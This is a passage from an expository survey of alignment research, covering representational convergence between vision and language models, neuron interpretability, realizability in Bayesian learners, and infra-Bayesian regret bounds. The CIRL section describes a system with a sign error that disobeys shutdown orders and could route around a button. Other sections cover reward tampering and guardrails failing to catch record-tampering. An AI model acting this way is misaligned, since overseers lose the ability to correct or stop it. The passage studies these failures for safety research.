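CKA = Σ A_ij B_ij / √(Σ A_ij² × Σ B_ij²)

CKA is 1 if the tables are identical except for scale. Unlike neighbor overlap, it depends on how similar the items are, not just on which ones are closest.

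The CKA score expected by chance also varies between networks. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives it as √(d_A × d_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of items and d_A and d_B are the two networks' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which each network's points spread out. With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.05 if each had an effective dimension of 50, and about 0.29 if each had one of 300. Larger networks can therefore look more alike without having learned anything in common.

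### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on one shared representation of the world as they become more capable, whatever their architecture or training data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

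Their main result was that better language models had a higher neighbor overlap with vision models, even vision models that had learned from images alone. The overlap was still small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) used the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions and got 0.135 for one typical pair, so the two models shared between one and two neighbors out of 10.

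Huh and colleagues explained the trend partly by inductive bias. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huh's team argued that networks tend toward simple solutions, that larger networks do so more strongly, and that learning more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them.

### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić checked how much of this trend was due to chance. They repeatedly shuffled the captions so that the images and captions no longer matched, recomputed the score each time, and set the new zero at the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. For example, if that level is 0.25 and the real score is 0.40, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

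Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, so one pair may score well by luck. Gröger and colleagues also corrected for this by repeating the whole search for each shuffle.

They applied this to 204 pairs made from 12 language models and 17 vision models. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement or exact distances, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

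Shi and colleagues found in October that the calibration itself can remove a trend. The zero point for a best match depends on the layers with the highest chance level, and for CKA that level rises with effective dimension. The correction can therefore grow faster than the score as models get larger. The table shows the average rank correlation between model size and CKA in four families of language models, where 1 means the score always rises with size.

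| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues calibrated scores at one fixed layer instead, the trend kept its direction in all four families. Global convergence is therefore still an open question. Two of the families include only three model sizes each, too few to establish a trend either way.

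Huh and colleagues capped unusually large activations before comparing networks. Shi and colleagues also measured BLOOMZ at its middle layers without this step, and the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 and in neighbor overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but it is awkward for everyone in the dispute because neighbor overlap was supposed to be the robust measure.

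### Larger test sets

In a set of only 1,024 items, two networks may agree on an item's neighbors because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the nearest image may show a different car in the same pose, while the nearest caption may describe the same model of car from another angle.

They enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions. The overlap between their main vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with 10 neighbors, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with a single neighbor. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When they kept the number of neighbors at 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore seem to share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

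An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, but networks with the same representation would give each item the same neighbors in a collection of any size.

Koepke and colleagues also measured 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the 2024 study. Newer models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not have the higher overlap that the old trend predicted, though the trend partly continued on tests closer to plain text prediction. Longer image descriptions increased the overlap only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain most of the gap.

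Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because the 10 nearest items in a larger collection are much closer, which makes the test stricter. In their own experiment, they increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384. Each doubling multiplied the typical overlap between vision and language models by about 0.67, compared with the 0.5 expected from chance alone. The factor was 0.86 for pairs of vision models and 0.99 for copies of one language model trained from different random seeds.

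This explains why the studies disagree, but the stricter test still counts against the strong hypothesis, since a claim about one shared representation should pass it. The two kinds of model also differ in more than how they stretch the same distances. Shi and colleagues allowed for any stretching that keeps distances in the same order, and it typically explained about 0.1% of the mismatch or less beyond what simple rescaling explained.

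In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that networks do converge globally if one ignores distances. For each network, they found the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and then counted the links that each pair of networks shared. All 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and the score generally rose with model size. This trend faded when they also required the lengths of the links to agree. Their strictest tests required agreement to within a small fraction of 1%, but the trend was already weakening under milder ones.

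However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links connect an item to its nearest neighbor. The tree therefore mostly measures neighbor overlap again and adds little evidence of global convergence.

Training methods also affect whether networks converge. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, very simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs they compared at each sample size agreed closely on distances or neighbors, even with a lot of data. Adding weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made agreement reliable once each network was trained on a few thousand examples.

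Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, raise the possibility that the remaining agreement simply reflects the human origin of all the data. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similar structure doesn't establish what either network represents.

### Comparisons with people

Networks could agree with each other and still differ from people. Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, compared more than 200 trained networks with macaques, US adults and children, and Tsimane' people, an indigenous group in Bolivia. Each network and participant chose the picture that best matched a sample. The three tasks, from least to most abstract, involved similarity of appearance and meaning, regularity of shape, and relations between objects.

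As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices, like the monkeys', moved further from those of human adults. Yet the networks' internal representations shared some structure with every human group. Architecture, size, training method and the use of language in training all affected how closely a network matched people.

Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues, in *Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts*, tested five older image classifiers on 43 concepts such as symmetry and parallel lines. Each test has six pictures, and the task is to find the one that doesn't show the concept. The classifier's answer is the picture whose activations are least similar to the rest. The best classifier was right 40% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

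The reported human accuracies of 90.7% and 62.8% match the share of concepts on which two groups did better than chance (39 and 27 out of 43), so the results by type of concept allow a fairer comparison with the classifiers. On Euclidean geometry, the best classifier scored 75%, while the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with little formal schooling, scored 84%. On transformations such as rotation, the scores were 12.5% and 35%. The classifiers probably do badly on transformations partly because developers often train them to ignore such changes, so that a rotated cat still counts as a cat.

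Newer networks may match humans more closely. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Campbell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found human-like sensitivity to squares and parallelograms in two larger models, while an older classifier performed more like a baboon. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) found that, among 86 networks, those trained on more data predicted people's choices better, and that training on images together with text also seemed to help.

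Networks that match people may do so for different reasons. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports that people judge the similarity of objects mainly by meaning, whereas image networks rely mainly on visual properties. A network could therefore group most objects as people do but still err when appearance and meaning conflict, such as when someone replaces a diamond with a fake.

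Brain imaging studies have also given mixed results. In the 25 studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, larger language models tended to predict brain activity better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the larger models' advantage shrank or even reversed. CKA has a similar problem.

### Chess concepts that people lacked

Most of these networks learned from photographs people took or text people wrote. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned only by playing against itself, so it is a better test of whether a very capable system needs human concepts. Earlier researchers had found many familiar chess concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ones in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

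Researchers studying AlphaZero treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, and searched for directions associated with its choice of one line of play over another. They kept only concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another AI system could learn from examples and use to choose better moves.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's moves in other examples, all four found its moves more often than before. In one position, most players would continue an attack on one side of the board with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side.

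So a system can learn human concepts without human data, and can also learn concepts that people lack but are able to pick up, which is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis. However, the second filter discarded concepts that were hard to teach, so the experiment can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The search would also have missed any concept that isn't a single direction. And because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, the results of games can eventually show that a new concept is good, but a new concept of harm would have no such test.

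### Reading individual neurons

Comparing whole networks does not show what their parts represent. Many researchers had concluded that a single neuron usually represents several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents several concepts with each one.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was largely a misreading. One famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. Almost none of the neurons in the classifier's last layer had seemed interpretable. After standard improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, Cammarata could easily interpret 99% to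 100% of them.

For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and some researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

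Other work supports part of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's computations can be described about as compactly with its own neurons as with the features that researchers extract using a separately trained network. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship program, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in a Llama model contributes the name "John" for questions about both a password cracker and a Gospel, so it contributes a single concept even though the questions that activate it are unrelated.

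Individual neurons may be readable even if a whole model isn't. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active 7.8% of the relevant neurons in one model, and its loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Explaining a single prediction therefore means reading more neurons as models grow.

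These findings make human compatibility, the third claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis, somewhat more plausible, because people can describe what many neurons do. But the findings don't establish that different networks have the same neurons, or that a neuron's label stays accurate in unusual cases. The improved version of InceptionV1 shows that architecture affects how readable a network is, although in this case the changes that helped it learn also made it more readable.

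Neurons are already useful for safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to help an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. But neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples at detecting harmful text.

### What a guarantee could use

The best-supported form of the convergence conjecture is the modest claim that capable networks that learn from data about the same world tend to agree on broad categories. The evidence that this agreement keeps growing with capability is weaker, given the results from newer language models and from a different treatment of large activations. Today's vision and language models probably do not converge on one complete representation.

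One precise version of the modest claim is that any vision model and any language model above stated levels of performance share at least 10% of their neighbors, when the number of neighbors is 1% of a published collection. Anyone with the models could easily test this. A developer might use such a result to argue that a few labels are enough to locate a broad category, such as animals or vehicles, in a new network.

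Agreement on broad categories would be of little use for a guarantee of honest reporting, which depends on the finer distinctions where the networks disagree. A scene with a stolen diamond and a well-faked camera image belongs to the same broad category as a scene with a safe diamond. Two networks could both group the faked scene with the safe ones and still get a perfect score on broad categories.

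Neighbor overlap is also an average. If two networks disagreed completely about the neighbors of 10 items out of 1,024, their score would fall by only about 1% of its value, and those 10 might be the only cases of tampering. A more useful experiment would use only pairs of scenes that look alike but differ in a fact people care about. Researchers could then measure whether capable networks separate the two scenes in each pair, and whether they do so in the same way as people who know the facts.

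## The assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses

Networks can agree with each other and with people and still all be wrong about the world. Theorems that assume realizability rule this out by requiring the truth to be among the learner's hypotheses, with a prior probability above zero. The misfit inequality for weak-to-strong students similarly required the student's set of functions to contain the true one.

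Agnostic learning does not make this assumption. It guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as its best hypothesis, which may be poor.

### The Bayesian guarantee

Log loss measures how unexpected an event was under a forecast. If the forecast gave the event probability p, the loss is log2(1/p) bits, so it is one bit for an event forecast at 50% and about 20 bits for an event forecast at one in a million.

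A Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted mixture of its hypotheses. Let w be the prior weight of the true one. The probability that the mixture gives to all the data is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, so it is at least as large as the true hypothesis's term:

P_learner(data) ≥ w × P_true(data)

Taking logarithms gives

learner's loss − loss of someone who knows the truth ≤ log2(1/w)

If the learner gives the truth a prior weight w of 2^(-20), its total log loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most 20 bits, however long it runs. Over a million predictions, that is an average of at most 0.00002 bits each. But all 20 bits could come from a single prediction, in which the learner gave a one-in-a-million chance to a disaster that was nearly certain.

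*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that a Bayesian learner has this kind of guarantee relative to each of its hypotheses, true or not, so it is an agnostic learner for log loss. But if the truth is not among its hypotheses, its confidence may swing between them forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of hidden quantities and causes may be wrong. Wrong estimates of hidden quantities matter for alignment because the location of a stolen diamond is one such quantity.

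### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time, and starts with even odds. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four, so the odds are

4^(heads − tails)

After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 80. The odds are then about 10^48 to 1 in favor of one of the false hypotheses. The odds will eventually reverse, and the learner will become just as certain of the other false hypothesis.

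Compared with someone who knows the coin is fair, the learner loses about 0.32 bits per toss, or roughly 3,000 bits over 10,000 tosses. It would have done better to ignore the data and keep even odds between 20% and 80%, which give the correct forecast of 50%. Adding the fair coin as a third hypothesis would fix the problem. Even with a prior weight of 2^(-20), that hypothesis would typically overtake the other two within about 100 tosses.

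Leaving out the truth, which statisticians call misspecification, also causes trouble in ordinary statistics. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, studied linear regression with a model that wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. As the data grew, the learner favored increasingly complicated models instead of settling on a good simple one. Their remedy raises the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power, called the learning rate, which is chosen from the data. A small learning rate makes the learner update more cautiously. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites many other proposals for making Bayesian methods more robust.

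### Obeying and imitating people

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing exactly what the person wants, and learns about those wants from the person's actions. An order to shut down is then evidence that continuing would be bad. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a theorem by Milli and colleagues, which guarantees that when the system departs from the person's orders, the person does no worse on average than if it had obeyed, provided that the system has the correct posterior over what the person wants.

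In Carey's counterexample, a system chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system believes the risky path is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes that path whatever the person orders. The result is −50 in half of those cases, or 5% of the total, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the other 95% of cases can't make up for this, and the average is negative whatever the person does.

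A shutdown button doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey it. Every hypothesis the faulty system considers contains the same sign error, so it can't learn the truth from any order. Hard-coding obedience raises the achievable average to 0.9, but the problem returns if the system can find a route that avoids the button.

Carey therefore argues for guarantees that rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. This seems right for a shutdown button, which people need most when the rest of the system is faulty. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether the system's uncertainty about its reward is a benefit or a flaw. *Human Control* (2023) proved that a CIRL system shuts down when it should if four conditions hold: the system knows the person's values with certainty, it controls whether it shuts down, it knows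 what the person has observed, and the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. The first condition is even stronger than realizability.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that imitates a human demonstrator. The system keeps a shortlist of likely models of the demonstrator. It includes a model if that model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all more likely ones. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted model assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

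If the demonstrator's true policy has prior weight w, it stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The system asks for help less and less often, and events that would be very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. In a toy simulation of a travel agency with about half a million possible demonstrators, the system asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit.

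That example included the true demonstrator among the models. Suppose instead that the demonstrator chooses between two actions with equal probability, but the system considers only the 20% and 80% models, and α is 1/1,000. Once the demonstrator has chosen one action five more times than the other, which takes 25 questions on average, the odds between the models are 1,024 to 1 and only one model is left on the shortlist. A single model leaves no disagreement to ask about, so the system stops asking. Because it learns only from the demonstrator's answers, it will choose one action 80% of the time forever.

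The safety mechanism relies on agreement among models as a sign of accuracy, but without realizability the models can agree and still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is often infeasible. They suggest that the imitator may still be safe if the best available approximation of the demonstrator rarely causes disasters, but they do not prove it.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. One use would be as a guardrail that blocks another system's dangerous actions.

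Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, had already proved a theorem for such a guardrail. The guardrail uses the same kind of shortlist, but of theories about the world, and takes the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds this maximum.

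One experiment tested guardrails on a game with ten actions, in which too high a reward causes an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, always including the true one, so a 95% guarantee required the guardrail's parameter α to be below about 0.00005. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to zero, and explosions were frequent when α was close to 1.

If the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses and the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the learner's confidence moves to the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, which is their average extra log loss compared with the truth. Those hypotheses may still be badly wrong about harm. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each observation, and a hypothesis gives it a one-in-a-billion chance. This error adds less than 0.00001 bits per observation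 to the hypothesis's average log loss, so a tiny advantage in predicting ordinary events would outweigh it.

A learner may fail to identify the truth even when it is among its hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when somebody records it. The two predict the same data until the recording fails, so their relative odds never change. The same problem arises with the direct translator and the human simulator. With a small enough α, both theories of harm would probably stay on the shortlist. If the true theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt.

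The later safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires at least one of the learner's hypotheses to be a correct causal model. The paper defends this requirement by allowing programs of any length, which can express every known scientific model. The requirement is plausible for an ideal learner, but even if a correct program can be written down, a real network may be unable to run it and training may not find it.

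Their main theorem concerns a different risk, that training produces a predictor whose errors help cause a specified harm. It bounds the probability of this by C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The theorem defines danger relative to the ideal Bayesian posterior, not the truth, so if the posterior fails to predict a hazard, a predictor that also fails to predict it can count as safe.

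The argument that R is small assumes that a predictor must make many coordinated mistakes to cause harm. In one illustration, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must make 10,000 mistakes for harm to occur. If 1% of predictors make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only a fraction 10^(-20,000) of predictors make them all. But independence is doubtful, because one blind spot could cause all 10,000, much as training on insecure code led models to misbehave on unrelated questions. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors at each level of loss. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many, but it would not prove the claim even if it found none. LawZero, the organization developing Scientist AI, also says the safety case depends on its assumptions.

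### A conjecture about memory

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) states an assumption about inductive bias with unusual precision. The paper's agent works in a sealed room with a human operator who enters its rewards. The agent maximizes reward only within the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode, so it has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

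"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves that an agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would, assuming that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy. But the agent might believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody outside could later change, rather than the number the operator enters. Both beliefs lead to equally good predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

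The prior favors the harmless model by penalizing memory. A world model that uses ℓ cells of working memory during an episode gets a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1/1,000, three extra cells make a model a billion times less likely. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards in an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode influenced. The Space Requirements Assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

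The assumption that harmful models need more memory than harmless ones resembles the conjecture that honest reporting is simpler, with memory in place of description length. The assumption seems reasonable, since modeling the room and the outside world should take more memory than modeling the room alone, but the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that successful game-playing agents used more memory in larger environments, which doesn't test whether harmful models need more than harmless ones.

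A severe penalty also slows learning, because it lowers the true model's prior weight. If modeling the room takes a million cells and β is 1/1,000, the Bayesian bound on excess loss rises to about ten million bits.

### Whether a learner can contain its world

Agents like this one have to consider models of the entire world, including the computer they run on. *Embedded Agency* argues that a real agent cannot do this, because a complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, which would be as large as the agent. A short program might still describe the world's laws, but the agent couldn't run it in full detail.

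The usual reply is that a good approximation is enough. For prediction, this is partly true. If some hypothesis with prior weight w loses an average of ε bits per observation compared with the truth, then after n observations

expected excess loss ≤ log2(1/w) + εn

With w = 2^(-20), ε = 0.001 and a million observations, the bound is 1,020 bits. The average per observation is still tiny, but the total is no longer limited to 20 bits. A total of 1,020 bits would allow about 50 disasters that the learner considered one-in-a-million chances.

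*Embedded Agency* adds that approximation doesn't address self-reference. If the builders of a road always read the map of it and then build a different route, no map can be accurate, however detailed. Similar problems arise when agents predict one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) constructs a set of hypotheses that includes the truth even for such agents, but it relies on oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about what programs will do. Infra-Bayesianism instead uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

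### How to refute realizability

Realizability has an exact definition, so it does well on the first of the four questions for conjectures about generalization. But the guarantees also depend on the size of w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda could offer no general advice on estimating it.

A tester who builds a simulated world can easily leave the truth out of the learner's hypotheses. The exploding game and travel agency tests would be more informative if someone repeated them with approximations of varying quality in place of the truth.

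If anyone can compute the learner's predictions, a critic can also test the assumption publicly by publishing a rival forecasting program before the data arrive. A third party then only has to add up the two programs' losses. If the truth has a prior weight of at least w, the probability that the rival finishes a fixed run of data at least log2(1/w) + k bits ahead of the learner is at most 2^(-k). With w = 2^(-20), for example, a lead of 40 bits has at most about a one-in-a-million chance. In the coin example, a program that always forecasts 50% would usually win within about 100 tosses.

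The test doesn't work if the learner considers every program, because the rival is then one of its hypotheses and the learner can never fall further behind the rival than the rival's prior weight allows. A larger set of hypotheses therefore makes realizability more plausible but harder to refute, and a learner that considers every program is impossible to run.

Results from small simulated worlds are also weak evidence about large neural networks, which don't compute an exact posterior over an explicit list of hypotheses. Exact realizability is almost certainly false for any learner that people could build and run in the real world, so a useful guarantee would have to specify how large an error it can tolerate.

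## Learning theory that does without realizability

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, treats realizability as a defect to remove from the theory of learning agents. In 2018 she set out a research program called the learning-theoretic agenda. Since 2020 she and Alexander Appel have developed one part of it, infra-Bayesianism, which replaces complete hypotheses about the world with partial ones.

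### What the agenda wants to prove

The agenda's goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Researchers could use it to build models in which to prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least to state well-supported conjectures about it. Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory nobody can be confident that experimental results extend to new domains, scales and architectures. One hoped-for application is Physicalist Superimitation, a hypothetical design for an AI that would learn its user's values and act on them.

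The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. A real agent can only plan with simpler hypotheses, and these won't include a true description of the real world.

Agnostic learning theory is well developed for prediction, but much less so for reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions affect what happens next. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Diffractor (Appel's forum name) and Vanessa, proposes replacing realizability with the weaker assumption that the environment has some easily computed properties an agent can exploit, such as "every other bit is a 0".

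### Betting on half of a sequence

Suppose a machine prints 1,000 bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits follow no known rule. Before each bit, an agent can bet on 0, bet on 1, or pass. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2.

A Bayesian needs a probability for every bit, including the odd ones. Say it starts with two equally likely hypotheses:

- A: even bits are always 0, and each odd bit has a 99% chance of being 1.
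- B: every bit is a fair coin toss.

If half the odd bits are 1s, then after 40 bits the probability of the data is 0.99^10 × 0.01^10 ≈ 9 × 10^(-21) under A and 2^(-40) ≈ 9 × 10^(-13) under B. The odds are about 100 million to 1 in favor of B, so the Bayesian stops betting. It has abandoned a true rule about the even bits because its only hypothesis with that rule also included a bad guess about the odd bits.

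A credal set is a set of probability distributions that an agent treats as one incomplete hypothesis. The credal set for "even bits are 0" contains every distribution in which the even bits are certain to be 0, however the odd bits are distributed. The agent judges each plan by its lowest expected winnings under any distribution in the set.

| Plan for even bits | Plan for odd bits | Worst-case expected total |
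|---|---|---|
| Bet on 0 | Pass | $500 |
| Bet on 0 | Toss a coin to choose the bet | $250 |
| Bet on 0 | Bet on 0 | −$500 |
| Pass | Pass | $0 |

The best plan is to bet on the even bits only. Its $500 is guaranteed even if an opponent chooses the odd bits.

A Bayesian could do equally well here by adding a hypothesis that even bits are 0 and odd bits are fair coin tosses. But if a correct bet on an odd bit paid $3, the Bayesian would expect to gain 50 cents from each such bet and would make all 500 of them. An opponent who could predict its bets would take $1,000 from it. The agent with the credal set would toss a coin to choose each of these bets. As long as the opponent can't foresee the tosses, this gains an expected 50 cents per bet whatever the odd bits are. At the original stakes the agent passes on odd bits, which would give up an expected $350 if each odd bit actually had a 90%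 chance of being 1.

A Bayesian with enough hypotheses can also discover the rule. Solomonoff induction predicts using all computable hypotheses, and Kosoy cites a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a version of it learns to predict a computable, deterministic part of a sequence even when the whole sequence is uncomputable. However, Solomonoff induction is itself uncomputable, and in 2023 Kosoy listed versions with limited memory or time as a direction for further research.

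### Worst cases and regret

For a credal set K, the rule is to choose the action a that maximizes

min over P in K of E_P[reward of a]

Mathematicians require K to be closed and convex, so it includes every weighted average of its members. This doesn't change the worst case.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on either color less when the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability of red explains this, because the values of the red and black bets would then add up to $100 for each urn. If the credal set for the second urn allows any chance of red from 40% to 60%, each bet on that urn is worth $40.

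An agent that has to learn which credal set is correct needs a measure of how well it is doing. Its regret after N rounds is

N × (best guaranteed reward per round if it knew the correct set) − (expected total reward it earns)

The second term assumes the worst behavior the correct set allows. In the betting game, suppose the agent knows that the even bits are either all 0 or all 1. It can pass on the first even bit and bet correctly on all the others. It misses $1, so its regret is $1 however long the game lasts.

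Several partial hypotheses can be true at once. "Every fourth bit is 0" is also true of the machine, but it guarantees only $250. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis will do at least about as well as the most useful true hypothesis guarantees.

Updating on new information requires some care. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In environment 1, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In environment 2, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

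The agent's best plan without randomizing is to always say "tails", which earns an average of 0.5 in environment 1 and 0.75 in environment 2. Naming the side that came up would earn 1 and 0.25, which has a lower worst case. But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only the rewards still available, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent has no reason to follow its plan. Diffractor and Vanessa solve this by having the agent record the expected reward from the branch that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in environment 1 and 0.25 in environment 2. With these added back, "tails" again has the better worst case.

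They also have a method for environments that predict the agent, such as builders who read a map of their road and then build a different route. The hypothesis includes an environment for each policy a predictor might foresee, with an enormous reward for the agent if its behavior ever contradicts the prediction. The worst case never includes that reward, so the agent plans as if the prediction will be correct. This simple version needs some technical repairs.

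### The regret theorems

Kosoy's 2024 thesis studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees an outcome. In one example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The expected number of leisure trips from one neighborhood is fixed but unknown, while the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split.

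The main theorem covers hypotheses that impose linear conditions on the average outcome. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, regret is at most

R × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N / S + D_Z² × C

D_Z is the dimension of the hypothesis space, D_W is the number of conditions each credal set imposes, and C is the range of possible rewards. R is large if the hypotheses are badly scaled, and S is small if a credal set meets the edge of the space of outcomes at a shallow angle. Since regret grows like √N, playing 100 times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round by a factor of ten.

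Regret grows only like log N if there is a gap between the hypotheses. The gap exists if, whenever an overly optimistic hypothesis leads the agent to a worse arm, the average outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that arm differ clearly from those the optimistic one allows. Kosoy sees the thesis mainly as support for the view that infra-Bayesianism is viable.

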